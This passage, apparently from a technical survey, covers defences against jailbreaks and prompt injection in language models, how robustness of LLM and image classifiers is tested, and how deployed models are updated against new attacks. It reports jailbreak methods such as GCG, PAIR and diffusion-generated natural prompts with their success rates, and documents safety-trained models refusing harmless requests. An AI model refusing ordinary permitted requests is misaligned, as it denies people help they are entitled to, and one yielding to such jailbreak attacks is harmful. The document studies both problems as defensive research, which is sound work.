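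On Pythia, this pruning raised GCG's success rate from 26% to 33%. Removing half the neurons raised it to 89%, and removing a random quarter of them raised it to 95%. The perturbations evidently stop transferring to the full model when pruning removes the wrong neurons from the surrogate.

Each cell below gives the success rates of random token suffixes and GCG, and the compute per training step in trillions of operations. The task is to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and clean accuracy was at least 94% throughout.

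| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Pythia-1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 93% / 97% / – | 98% / 99% / – | 73% / 97% / – |
| R2D2 | 8% / 58% / 3,750 | 7% / 35% / 331 | 5% / 19% / 162 |
| LAT, all weights | 0% / 2% / 167 | 6% / 10% / 66 | 1% / 14% / 29 |
| CAT with LoRA | 1% / 8% / 185 | 3% / 35% / 76 | 4% / 19% / 32 |
| LAT-ReFT | 5% / 15% / 140 | 38% / 26% / 39 | 14% / 33% / 20 |

The new method uses on average 29.6% fewer operations per step than LAT, but GCG attacks succeed 13 to 19 percentage points more often against models trained with the new method. On Qwen, even random suffixes succeed 38% of the time.

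The saving also varies from 16% on Llama to 41% on Qwen. The Llama figure apparently leaves out the saving from pruning. With the published layer settings, the paper's formula gives 140 trillion operations if the attack runs on the unpruned model and about 118 trillion if it runs on the surrogate. On Qwen, part of the saving comes from attacking a later layer than the LAT baseline does, which shortens each backward pass.

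The reduction in memory use is a stronger reason to use the method than the reduction in training time. Peak memory use fell by 56.6% on Pythia (from 25.4 to 11.0 GB) and by 73.8% on Qwen (from 56.4 to 14.8 GB), while time per step fell by 31.8% and 12.7%, respectively. He et al. did not measure memory use or time per step on the 8-billion-parameter model, where memory is most likely to run short.

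All these success rates come from short, ten-round GCG attacks, so a longer attack would probably break more of the defended classifiers. The ranking of the defenses also depends on the task. On spam detection with Pythia, GCG succeeded 8% of the time against LAT-ReFT, compared with 29% against LAT and 11% against R2D2.

### Whether the robustness carries over to text

CAT bounds its perturbations so tightly that the region around one token's embedding normally contains no other token. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether a model that resists these continuous perturbations also resists token changes.

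Xhonneux and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under continuous attack and its loss under GCG. The reported p-value of 0.0075 matches a sample of four models, so this is weak support for a general rule. *HarmBench*-style tests do show large gains against GCG, but the trained models can still fail often when the attacker can choose among several methods. *MixAT* counts a request as broken if any of seven attacks succeeds. By that measure, Llama-3-8B trained with CAT failed on 82.5% of requests, although GCG alone succeeded on only 7.5%. The publicly released LAT model failed on 40%, and one that the *MixAT* team retrained with the public code failed on 67.5%.

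MixAT keeps the continuous attack but starts half the training batches from reworded requests, which a language model produces for under a dollar per run. This lowered the failure rate on Llama-3-8B to 25%. Adding GCG to a tenth of the training samples lowered it to 15%, but training took nearly eight times as long. Preparing every attack in advance would also save compute, but it raised the failure rate to 52.5%.

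Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, found a gap that MixAT doesn't close. They used a diffusion language model, which can fill in a prompt for a given response, to write natural-sounding prompts that lead to harmful answers. The results are for Llama-3-8B and 100 requests:

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Natural prompts | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
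|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| LAT | 9% | 15% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| MixAT with GCG | 4% | 3% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Natural prompts without continuous attacks | 20% | 13% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| Natural prompts with CAT (DAT) | 8% | 8% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

The two kinds of training protect against different attacks, and only DAT, which combines them, is reasonably robust to both. DAT has an advantage in the fourth column because its training prompts come from the same generator as the test attack. It also needs extra compute before training starts. Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 prompts for each of 100 harmful behaviours, tested them on the target model and kept the best 16. They matched the number of weight updates across methods but not the compute used for this preparation.

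LAT also transfers poorly when the suffix is long relative to the input. In a password-checking task with inputs of 12 to 20 tokens, GCG attacks with a ten-token suffix succeeded 88% of the time against a classifier trained with LAT and 92% of the time against an undefended one. R2D2, which trains on real tokens, reduced the success rate to 4%.

In the most recent test, the extra gradient steps of continuous adversarial training brought no benefit. *SecPO* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in text that the model is processing. Attacks succeeded 2.2% to 7.0% of the time after six versions of continuous training, compared with 1.8% after training on fixed text attacks. That low baseline left little room for improvement.

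Theory partly explains the cases that do transfer. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) analyses why embedding perturbations can protect against token attacks and uses the analysis to derive an extra penalty for CAT. For token-based training, *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier result that training on suffixes of one length can protect against quadratically longer ones. If this result holds, the search during training can use much shorter suffixes than the attacker will.

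### Model size and training compute

A larger model isn't reliably harder to jailbreak. *HarmBench* found no relation between size and robustness within six model families, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, but large differences between families. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) reports results consistent with this for Qwen 2.5 models from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and notes that attack success rises predictably with the attacker's compute. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) argues for varying model size, defence compute and attack compute together, because a result at one level of attack compute may not hold at another.

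Adversarial training remains affordable as models grow. *MixAT* estimates that CAT cost $20 for a 7-billion-parameter model, $57 for 14 billion and $113 for 32 billion, while MixAT cost $11, $30 and $53. MixAT is cheaper only because it uses 300 updates instead of 760. Each MixAT update takes longer than a CAT update, by about 52% for the 7-billion-parameter model, 34% for 14 billion and 17% for 32 billion. On the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, at least one attack succeeded on 82.5% of requests after CAT and 7.5% after MixAT. These tests used only 40 requests, so each request changes the result by 2.5 percentage points, but the gap is too large to be noise.

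More varied training prompts also help. When Hu and colleagues increased the number of natural prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16, the success rate of that attack fell from 54% to 22%. Sixteen ineffective prompts gave less protection than one effective prompt, so compute is better used for filtering prompts than for adding more.

### Refusing harmless requests

The main side effect of this training is that models refuse more harmless requests, which general benchmarks barely detect. In Hu and colleagues' tests, CAT changed Llama-3-8B's MMLU score by only 0.1 points but reduced the share of harmless requests the model answered from 66.0% to 46.4%. Those requests come from XSTest, which contains safe questions that resemble unsafe ones. *MixAT* scores the same test differently and reports even larger drops. Undefended models answered at least 98% of the requests, while CAT models answered 42%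 to 52%, MixAT models 40% to 74%, and the R2D2 model 34%.

Some refusals of harmless requests come from the style of the training data. Xhonneux and colleagues found that the R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but answered the same request when it began with "Could you please". The model also answered harmful requests that were worded politely. It had partly learned to refuse commands, because most harmful requests in its training data were commands.

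The attacks used in training also affect which requests a model refuses. The model in *CHASE* (2026), trained against prompts rewritten by an attacking model, tended to refuse harmless requests involving fiction, role-play or games, which are also common disguises for harmful requests. *Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) reports that refusals of borderline requests rose sharply after latent adversarial training (LAT).

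A team that trained with LoRA can adjust this trade-off without retraining by multiplying the low-rank correction by a constant. For MixAT on Zephyr-7B, values between 0.5 and 1 kept good robustness with little loss of usefulness, while values above 1 caused many more refusals. Each value still needs its own evaluation, which should include harmless requests written in the same style as the harmful training examples.

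## Checking robustness without a large evaluation budget

For a small network trained with a fast method, the final test can take longer than the training. Pan and Yao trained a ResNet-18 with LIET in 43 minutes. In *Less is More* (2025), Melis, Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack on a PreActResNet-18, which took 548 seconds for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images on an RTX A6000. At that rate, the full test set would take about an hour and a half. Large networks take far longer to test. In *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (2025), Pan, Wu and colleagues put the time for two leading CIFAR-10 models at about 115 and 177 hours on one V100.

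Evaluators can do most of the screening with attacks that need less compute, because a network that a weak attack breaks is not robust. If the weak attack fails, a stronger one may still succeed.

### Four tests, in order of cost

The times below are for a network the size of a ResNet-18 on the same A6000. The first is an estimate based on the number of passes.

1. After every epoch, run PGD-10 on the same 1,000 held-out images (about 2 seconds). This catches most collapses and picks the checkpoint.
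2. On the few candidate models, run AutoAttack's two Auto-PGD attacks on 1,000 images (a little over 2 minutes).
3. On the chosen model, run all of AutoAttack on the full test set (an hour and a half). These images should have played no part in any earlier choice.
4. If the defence does anything unusual when it makes a prediction, write an attack for it. This takes more working time than GPU time.

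Melis and colleagues' measurements support splitting AutoAttack in this way. Each cell gives the accuracy that remains and the total time so far, on 1,000 images at 8/255:

| Attacks run so far | PreActResNet-18 | WideResNet-28-10 | Sparse ResNet-18 with masked gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 61.2%, 20 s | 71.4%, 74 s | 35.7%, 22 s |
| plus targeted Auto-PGD | 58.6%, 139 s | 67.8%, 556 s | 24.4%, 193 s |
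| plus targeted FAB | 58.6%, 308 s | 67.8%, 1,258 s | 24.4%, 359 s |
| plus Square Attack | 58.6%, 548 s | 67.8%, 2,449 s | 13.5%, 672 s |

On the two adversarially trained networks, the first two attacks gave the same result as all four in about a quarter of the time. On the third network, Square Attack lowered accuracy by another 11 points. Nobody can be sure in advance that a new model will behave like the first two, so the final test needs all four attacks.

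### Why PGD scores run high

Pan and Yao's CIFAR-10 results show how much the choice of attack matters. The last column is the Constraint Relaxation (CR) attack, described below.

| Method | PGD-10 | PGD-50 | AutoAttack | CR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 55.05% | 54.17% | 50.49% | 50.51% |
| LIET | 56.69% | 55.97% | 49.99% | 49.93% |
| SSAT | 52.40% | 51.46% | 38.33% | 38.32% |
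| ELLE | 50.74% | 47.19% | 32.46% | 39.77% |

The score of SSAT, a single-step method from 2021, falls by less than a point between 10 and 50 PGD steps, so the attack appears to have converged. However, AutoAttack lowers the score by another 13 points. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* summarises a 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues that includes diverse and adaptive attacks as well as a convergence check. Testing SSAT with PGD alone would meet the convergence requirement but not the requirement for diverse attacks.

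Weak attacks also change the ranking of methods. Under PGD-50, seven fast methods beat PGD training with weight averaging, LIET by 1.8 points, but none of them beats it under AutoAttack.

Very short attacks are even less reliable. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, a collapsed network kept 86% accuracy under a three-step PGD attack with steps of 2/255. If the attack starts from the original image, it can change a pixel value by at most 6/255, short of the 8/255 bound. Using more steps doesn't fully solve the problem, because another collapsed network in the same paper scored 25.6% under PGD-50 but 7.6% under AutoAttack.

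*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) identifies the fixed step size as one of two reasons ordinary PGD can fail. Auto-PGD instead starts with a step size of twice the perturbation bound and checks its progress at set intervals. If fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and restarts from the best point so far.

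The other is the cross-entropy loss. Multiplying all of a network's class scores by 1,000 changes no prediction, but a lead of 1 becomes a lead of 1,000. The probability of the correct class then rounds to exactly 1, the gradient rounds to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein's replacement, the difference of logits ratio, divides out the scale:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

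Here $z_y$ is the score of the correct class, and $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the first class is correct, scores of 5, 3 and 1 give −0.5, and so do scores of 5,000, 3,000 and 1,000.

Across 43 models, average accuracy was 54.84% under the strongest fixed-step PGD setting tested with cross-entropy loss. Auto-PGD with the same loss lowered this to 54.00%, and switching to the DLR loss lowered it to 48.53%, so the loss mattered much more than the step size. On more than 50 published models, the full ensemble of attacks gave lower accuracy than the original papers reported for nearly all of them, by over ten points for 13.

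### Widening the bound during the search

The CR attack allows the search to leave the permitted region temporarily. A short PGD attack first shows which wrong classes score highest. The attack then aims at these classes one at a time, taking up to 150 steps for each in stages of 30. The step size α halves at the start of each stage, and the clipping limit changes within it:

$$\varepsilon' = \begin{cases}\varepsilon+\alpha & \text{for the first 10 steps}\\ \varepsilon-\alpha & \text{for step 21 only}\\ \varepsilon & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

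With a bound of 8/255, α is 4/255 in the first stage. The limit is 12/255 for ten steps, goes back to 8/255, drops to 4/255 for one step and returns to 8/255. In the second stage, the wider and narrower limits are 10/255 and 6/255. After every step, the attack clips a copy of the image to 8/255 and tests that copy, so every successful example is within the original bound.

Pan and colleagues report that CR found lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on 95 of 105 public models, with 38 times fewer forward passes and 16 times fewer backward passes on average. For the record CIFAR-10 network, CR measured 73.59% robust accuracy using 108 forward and 65 backward passes per image, while AutoAttack measured 73.71% using 5,810 and 1,431.

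The wider bound explains little of that saving in compute. Without it, the same attack gave 73.71% on the record network, the same as AutoAttack. Most of AutoAttack's forward passes come from Square Attack, which CR leaves out. CR also tries few target classes and repeats the search only for images close to being misclassified. A fairer comparison is with Auto-PGD on the DLR loss alone, which gave 67.78% on one WideResNet-28-10 with about 650 forward and 650 backward passes. CR still needed far fewer, giving 67.55% with 104 forward and 62 backward passes.

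Omitting Square Attack matters when gradients are misleading. Judging by the averages, ELLE's collapsed run on CIFAR-10 scored about 3% under AutoAttack but 25% under CR. CR is therefore a good replacement for the second test in the procedure, but not for the third. In the second test, it should take about 20 seconds per 1,000 images.

### How many images are enough

A test set is a sample, and its score has a sampling error even if the attack is perfect. For accuracy *p* on *n* images, the 95% margin is approximately

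$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 50% robust accuracy, the 95% margin of error is ±3.1 points for 1,000 images and ±1.0 for 10,000. The leading fast methods differ by tenths of a point, and reducing the margin to ±0.1 would take almost a million images. A test on about 1,000 images, as in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, can show that a network is robust but can't rank it against others with similar robust accuracy. Jailbreak tests are often smaller, and an attack success rate of 36% on 100 requests has a margin of more than ±9 points.

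LIET's standard deviation of 0.15 points across seeds does not contradict this. All three networks were tested on the same 10,000 images, so the deviation doesn't measure how much the scores would change with a different set of images.

### Comparing models on the same images

Two networks tested on the same *n* images share most of their sampling error, and only the images on which their results differ affect the comparison. If the first network alone classifies *a* images correctly under attack and the second alone classifies *b* correctly, the difference in accuracy is (*a* − *b*)/*n*, with a 95% margin of error of about ±1.96√(*a* + *b*)/*n*.

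Pan's correlation of 0.82 between healthy networks means that two of them with 50% accuracy disagree on roughly 9% of images, assuming that each image either passes or fails. Suppose that, out of 10,000 images, 475 pass only on the first network and 425 only on the second. The first network's accuracy is then 0.5 points higher, with a margin of ±0.6 points, so the difference could be due to chance. The margin would be ±1.4 points if each network were tested on a separate set of 10,000 images.

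The same method can compare two attacks on one network. On a WideResNet-28-10, CR broke 18 images that AutoAttack missed and missed none that AutoAttack broke. The difference is only 0.18 percentage points, but if the attacks were equally strong, a split this one-sided would occur about once in 130,000 tests. Pan and colleagues also reran AutoAttack on those 18 images with 100 random seeds, and ten of the images survived every run. On a second network the split was 15 to 5, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

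Pairing compares trained networks, not training methods. Comparing methods requires repeating the training with different seeds. With three seeds per method and standard deviations near 0.15 points, the 95% margin on the difference between two methods is about ±0.3 points, so LIET's lead of 0.1 points over FGSM-PGI on CIFAR-10 could easily be due to chance. Methods that sometimes collapse require more runs, and their scores should be listed individually. For example, none of ELLE's three networks scored close to their average of 32.46%.

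### Signs of gradient masking

Any of these results is a reason to distrust a robustness score:

- Square Attack breaks many images that survived the gradient attacks.
- Accuracy rises when the bound grows, or stays well above chance at a huge bound. At 128/255 an attacker can turn every image plain grey, so a CIFAR-10 classifier should score 10% at most.
- Many pixel gradients are exactly zero, or dividing the class scores by 10 or 100 before the attack lowers robust accuracy. Croce and Hein found both in one published defence.
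- PGD works best with extremely large steps, such as twice the bound. This was common among the models on which Auto-PGD did worse than ordinary PGD.
- FGSM and PGD-10 point in unrelated directions. One of Pan's checkpoints had 43.2% validation accuracy under PGD-10 and 7.5% under AutoAttack, and the cosine between the two directions was 0.055.

A wide gap between PGD and AutoAttack results also needs explaining, but gradients are not always the cause. CR uses gradients and gave the same 38.3% for SSAT as AutoAttack, so the gap in that case probably comes from PGD's untargeted cross-entropy loss.

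### Attacking an unusual defence

AutoAttack's fixed settings suit ordinary networks. A defence that rounds values, picks a maximum or uses other images in the batch may need to be tested with an adaptive attack, which targets the weak point of that design.

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* describes such a case. Its classifier first predicts a class for every image in a batch, then averages the features of each predicted class and assigns each image to the class with the nearest average. An early version used only these averages. It seemed robust because a tiny change can abruptly switch a predicted class, which makes the gradient useless. The final version also uses stable averages from the training data.

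To test the defence, the researchers attacked two smoother substitutes: the ordinary classifier inside it and a copy of the defence that uses probabilities instead of hard class choices. They then ran the resulting images through the real defence and added Square Attack. In this test, their module raised the record-holding network's accuracy from 74.1% to 76.4%.

I would treat that gain as provisional. The protocol reports the lowest accuracy under any single attack, which is less strict than counting an image as robust only if it survives every attack. A team can also miss the weak point in its own defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks, and no single strategy would have worked on all of them.

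### What to report

Readers first need to know the norm and the size of the perturbation bound. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that FGSM-RS and N-FGSM score similarly under AutoAttack at 8/255 (43.2% and 44.4%), but score 0% and 30.3% at 12/255.

The name of the attack is not enough to reproduce it. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) warn that public libraries often contain rewritten attacks that nobody has checked against the original code, and that papers enforce compute limits inconsistently. A report should therefore give the code version, steps, restarts and number of test images. It also needs:

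- the score of every seed, including failed runs, and the rule for choosing the checkpoint
- the GPU model and number of GPUs, the training time, and the number of forward and backward passes per update
- peak memory, with the batch size and numerical precision
- any extra images, pretrained weights or teacher networks, and the compute used to produce them
- the number of tuning runs and the images used to judge them

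Compute used for tuning is the easiest to overlook. Pan's paper reports its tuning more fully than most, listing 32 runs on CIFAR-100, four of which produced the headline result of 27.15%. At about an hour each, the other 28 would take as long as 15 runs of PGD training, the slower method that Pan's method is meant to replace.

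## Updating a deployed model when new attacks appear

A model can pass every test at release and still fail against an attack published a year later. The new attack may change images in ways the original perturbation bound didn't cover. StAdv, for example, distorts an image by moving its pixels slightly, and ReColor shifts its colours. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) trained a CIFAR-10 network against ℓ2 attacks. The network kept 69.7% accuracy under those attacks but only 2.1% under StAdv.

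A few hours of fine-tuning are usually enough to make a deployed network robust to a new attack, but keeping it robust to earlier attacks is harder.

### A tolerance and a deadline

Dai and colleagues aim for *continual adaptive robustness*, a goal that Dai and other co-authors proposed in 2024. It measures a network by its loss under the worst attack known so far:

$$L_t(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{P\in K(t)} L\big(f_\theta(P(x)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

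*K(t)* is the set of attacks the defender knows about at time *t*, and *P(x)* is the image that attack *P* produces against the current network. The defender chooses a tolerated loss $\delta_{\text{known}}$, a larger one $\delta_{\text{unknown}}$, and a grace period Δ*t*. The requirement then depends on how recently an attack appeared:

- If any attack is newer than Δ*t*, the loss may be as high as $\delta_{\text{unknown}}$.
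- Otherwise, it must be at most $\delta_{\text{known}}$.

If each wrong answer counts as a loss of 1 and each right answer as 0, then one minus the loss is the *union accuracy*, the share of images that the network classifies correctly under every attack on the list. With tolerances of 0.5 and 0.8 and a grace period of 14 days, union accuracy must be at least 20% on the day a new attack appears and at least 50% two weeks later. The deployed model has to meet the 20% requirement by itself because no update exists yet, so initial training matters as well as the speed of the update.

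### Forgetting earlier attacks

The owner can retrain from scratch on all known attacks, fine-tune on the new attack alone, or fine-tune with replay, which keeps the old attacks in the training mixture. Replay regenerates the old attacks against the current weights, so it needs the original training images and the code for each attack.

Dai and colleagues compared these options with a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10. They trained it for 100 epochs against an ℓ2 attack with a bound of 0.5. They then introduced StAdv, an ℓ∞ attack at 8/255 and ReColor, in that order, and fine-tuned for 10 epochs each time. These are the results after the third update:

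| Update method | Clean | ℓ2 | StAdv | ℓ∞ | ReColor | Union of all four | Hours for last update | Hours in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New attack only | 90.4% | 66.5% | 3.9% | 29.6% | 69.0% | 2.5% | 3.1 | 16.1 |
| Replay, one attack per batch | 86.6% | 68.8% | 44.8% | 36.0% | 68.1% | 29.4% | 2.3 | 15.7 |
| Replay, strongest attack for each image | 83.6% | 66.2% | 57.5% | 37.8% | 69.3% | 36.0% | 8.5 | 26.8 |
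| New attack only, with penalty | 90.5% | 61.6% | 25.8% | 27.4% | 69.3% | 19.2% | 4.2 | 27.9 |
| Replay, one attack per batch, with penalty | 87.6% | 68.1% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 72.4% | 34.9% | 3.4 | 26.9 |

Fine-tuning on only the new attack made the network more robust to StAdv, but later updates removed most of that robustness. Accuracy under StAdv was 54.5% after the StAdv update, 11.2% after the ℓ∞ update and 3.9% after the ReColor update. As when a robust model is fine-tuned on clean images, the loss no longer includes the old attack.

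How much the network forgets depends on which attacks follow. Accuracy under the ℓ2 attack fell from 69.7% to 45.5% when the network trained on StAdv, but returned to 70.5% when it trained on the ℓ∞ attack. Training on one kind of pixel change evidently protects against the other, while training on StAdv, which bends the image, does not give the same protection. Accuracy on the newest attack alone would not show this forgetting, and neither would clean accuracy, which is highest in the rows with the most forgetting.

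The replay in the second row follows a method Croce and Hein proposed in 2022. It picks one attack for each batch, with a probability proportional to the model's recent error rate under that attack. If the error rates under three attacks are 30%, 45% and 65%, the method uses those attacks for about 21%, 32% and 46% of batches. This takes no more time than training on a single attack. Running every known attack on every image and keeping the strongest result gives 6.6 points more union accuracy, but the time per update grows with the number of attacks.

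### Keeping the class scores still

The penalty in the last two rows comes from a bound on how differently two attacks can affect the same network. Suppose the loss changes by at most $M_1$ for each unit of Euclidean distance between class scores. The losses under two attacks on one image then differ by at most $M_1$ times the distance between the resulting scores. By the triangle inequality, that distance is no greater than the sum of each attack's distance from the clean scores. Averaging over *n* images and allowing for sampling error gives, with probability at least 1 − ρ,

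$$L_1 - L_2 \le \frac{M_1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\max_{x'\in C_1(x_i)}\|f_\theta(x')-f_\theta(x_i)\|_2 + \max_{x'\in C_2(x_i)}\|f_\theta(x')-f_\theta(x_i)\|_2\Big) + M_2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\rho)}{2n}}$$

Here $L_1$ and $L_2$ are the average losses under the two attacks, $C_1(x)$ and $C_2(x)$ are the sets of images each attack can produce from *x*, and $M_2$ is the largest possible loss. With 10,000 images and ρ = 0.05, the last term is about 1.4% of $M_2$.

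Each attack has its own term in the sum. A defender who knows only the first attack can still reduce the first term, which lowers the bound on the gap to an attack that nobody has invented yet. The penalty, adversarial ℓ2 regularisation, does this directly:

$$\frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{x'\in C(x_i)}\|f_\theta(x')-f_\theta(x_i)\|_2$$

*C* is the set for the attack in use, *m* is the number of training images, and a single attack step approximates the maximum. The TRADES penalty is similar but uses the KL divergence to compare probabilities.

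The theory supports the penalty only loosely, so the argument for using it rests mainly on the experiments. The bound compares two attacks on one network, whereas forgetting is a change between the networks before and after an update. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't extended the bound to cover such changes.

There, it raised union accuracy from 29.44% to 34.92% when combined with one-attack-per-batch replay. Without replay, it slowed the forgetting, but accuracy under StAdv still fell from 61.5% to 25.8% over the next two updates.

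Dai and colleagues describe the extra training time as small. That is reasonable for the updates, which took 0.6 to 1.1 hours longer, but the penalty also nearly doubled the initial training time, from 8.7 to 17.2 hours. Over the whole sequence, training with the penalty took as long as strongest-attack replay without one and finished about one point lower in union accuracy. However, most of the extra work came before release, the last update took 3.4 hours instead of 8.5, and clean accuracy was four points higher.

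The longer initial training improves robustness even before any update. The penalised network had 48.2% accuracy under StAdv without training on it, and its union accuracy over all four attacks was 31.3%, compared with 1.2% for the unpenalised network. That union accuracy is higher than the unpenalised network reached after three updates with one-attack-per-batch replay. The StAdv figures come from a 20-step attack, so a stronger search might lower them. They also depend on the penalty weight. In a separate test with λ = 0.5 instead of 1, accuracy under StAdv was 17.4%.

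During initial training, the penalty can use random noise instead of the attack, which saves the attack step. For a network trained against the ℓ∞ attack, uniform noise raised accuracy under StAdv from 6.3% to 42.3% but lowered accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack from 51.0% to 40.6%. During fine-tuning, the noise version reduced union accuracy for many pairs of attacks, so it is suitable only for initial training.

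### Whether the tolerances are realistic

The penalised network with replay meets both example tolerances. When StAdv appears, its union accuracy over the two known attacks is at least 31.3%, above the temporary minimum of 20%. A 3.5-hour update raises this to 55.8%, above the 50% required within 14 days.

The model then fails both requirements when the ℓ∞ attack appears. Its union accuracy is about 15% that day and only 35.7% after the update. A faster update would not help, because no method in the comparison exceeded 38% once the list included the ℓ∞ attack. The tolerance for known attacks therefore has to allow for the hardest attack on the list.

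The 15% figure is partly a side effect of the StAdv update. The network's accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack fell from 34.0% before that update to 15.4% after it. An update against one attack can therefore weaken a model against another that nobody is testing yet. Keeping one or two attacks out of training and measuring accuracy under them after every update gives some warning of this.

### Retraining from scratch

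Training a new network on the strongest of the four attacks for each image reached 37.4% union accuracy in 61.1 hours. Choosing one attack at random for each batch reached 30.8% in 13.2 hours. These times count only the epochs up to the best checkpoint, which nobody knows in advance, so a real run would take longer.

On CIFAR-10, continual training with the penalty and replay falls between these two in union accuracy and has the best average accuracy across the four attacks (58.9%, compared with at most 54.5%). Dai and colleagues say this advantage seems specific to CIFAR-10. Training from scratch gave better results on CIFAR-100 and on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

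### Learning a new attack from a few examples

These updates assume that the defender can run the new attack at will. Often there are only some captured images. Wang, Ling and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Adversarial Defense*, designed a system, CAD, that updates from ten labelled examples per class, which is 100 images for CIFAR-10. It leaves the original classifier alone and trains a second network to handle attacked images:

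1. Train the second network on PGD images, and reserve space among its features for classes that it will need later.
2. When a new attack appears, discard the examples that the system already classifies correctly.
3. Freeze the feature layers and add a new set of output classes for the attack. Fine-tune only these outputs, for four epochs.
4. Store the average feature vector for each class under the new attack, and include these averages in later updates in place of the old images.
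5. Use a small third network to decide how much weight each image's answer gives to the original classifier and to the second network.

In CIFAR-10, "horse" is class 7 if numbering starts from zero. A horse image altered by the third new attack becomes class 37, and dividing 37 by ten leaves a remainder of 7, so the system still outputs "horse". Separate outputs let the network learn the new attack without moving the old decision boundaries much.

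Over nine attacks of varied types, average accuracy on the attacks seen so far fell from 94.5% to 78.2%. A version with plenty of examples and a separate network for each attack ended at 95.2%, so the limits on examples and memory lowered accuracy by 17 points. The stored averages raised accuracy after four attacks from 78.5% to 85.3%.

Discarding captured images saves little memory on CIFAR-10, where 100 of them take 0.3 MB. It is more useful when the images are large or privacy rules forbid keeping them.

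These accuracies are much higher than those of Dai and colleagues because CAD assumes a much weaker, gray-box attacker, who knows the original classifier's architecture and training data but not the defence. The attacks therefore target only the original classifier. An attacker who learned about the second and third networks could attack all three together. The frozen-backbone adapters described earlier lost nearly all their apparent robustness in that situation. CAD is a reasonable way to block known images quickly, but its accuracy does not measure white-box robustness.

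### Replay without stored data

An owner may have no access to the original training data or the old attacks, for example after buying a model from another company. Zhou and Hua (2024), in *Defense without Forgetting*, use the old model as the record of what it had learned. Their method, AIR, makes two altered copies of each new attacked image. One has random noise, cropping, rotation and erased patches, and the other is a blend with a second image. The loss then penalises the updated model if its outputs on these copies differ from the old model's:

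$$L_{\text{AT}} + \lambda_1\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(f_{\theta}(x_{\text{noise}})\,\|\,f_{\text{old}}(x_{\text{noise}})\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(f_{\text{old}}(x_{\text{mix}})\,\|\,f_{\theta}(x_{\text{mix}})\big)\Big] + \lambda_2 L_{\text{reg}}$$

$L_{\text{AT}}$ is the ordinary adversarial training loss on the new attack, and $L_{\text{reg}}$ keeps the model's outputs similar on an attacked image and its noisy copy. The method needs memory for a second set of weights. It also adds compute equivalent to at least eight forward passes per image, on top of the 23 for a PGD-10 update.

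The table shows CIFAR-10 results for a network that learns to resist PGD first and then trains on something else. Each cell gives accuracy under PGD, then accuracy on the second task:

| Method | PGD, then FGSM | PGD, then clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 17.1% / 60.2% | 15.2% / 83.6% |
| AIR | 43.0% / 52.3% | 41.2% / 77.0% |
| Training on both together | 42.6% / 49.8% | 44.9% / 72.6% |

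AIR preserves about as much PGD robustness as joint training, without using any of the old data. The sequence with clean images is the more convincing test. In the sequence from PGD to FGSM, forgetting may not be the only reason ordinary fine-tuning lowers PGD accuracy, because high FGSM accuracy with low PGD accuracy also resembles the collapse of single-step training. A PGD-trained model also would not normally need an update against FGSM at the same bound. AIR would be more useful if it also worked for attacks as different as StAdv and ℓ∞.

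### Small patches for large models

Sending out a full set of new weights for every attack is awkward when the model is large. In *Elytra*, Neddo, Atindama and colleagues (2025) propose using LoRA corrections as security patches. A patch can be a few megabytes, and the owner can remove it if it causes problems. Neddo and colleagues trained rank-16 patches for two vision transformers that classify traffic signs, for four epochs each. By their count, this trains 99.7% fewer parameters than fine-tuning all but three layers.

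They made a separate patch for each of five attacks: FGSM, PGD, AutoAttack, and square and circular stickers. The results for the ViT-B model show how the patches combine:

| Patches | Clean | PGD | Square sticker | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7% | 75.1% | 89.1% | 73.7% |
| AutoAttack patch only | 99.0% | 98.5% | 93.6% | 97.9% |
| Five trained separately, then merged | 59.3% | 53.1% | 52.3% | 54.0% |
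| Five trained in sequence | 99.4% | 98.8% | 98.7% | 98.4% |

Merging two separately trained patches mostly worked, but merging all five left the model worse than with no patch. Each patch had been trained to correct the original model, so it did not suit a model that four other patches had already changed. Training each patch on top of the previous ones avoids this problem, and reversing the order made almost no difference. However, the owner can then safely remove only the most recent patch, because later patches depend on earlier ones.

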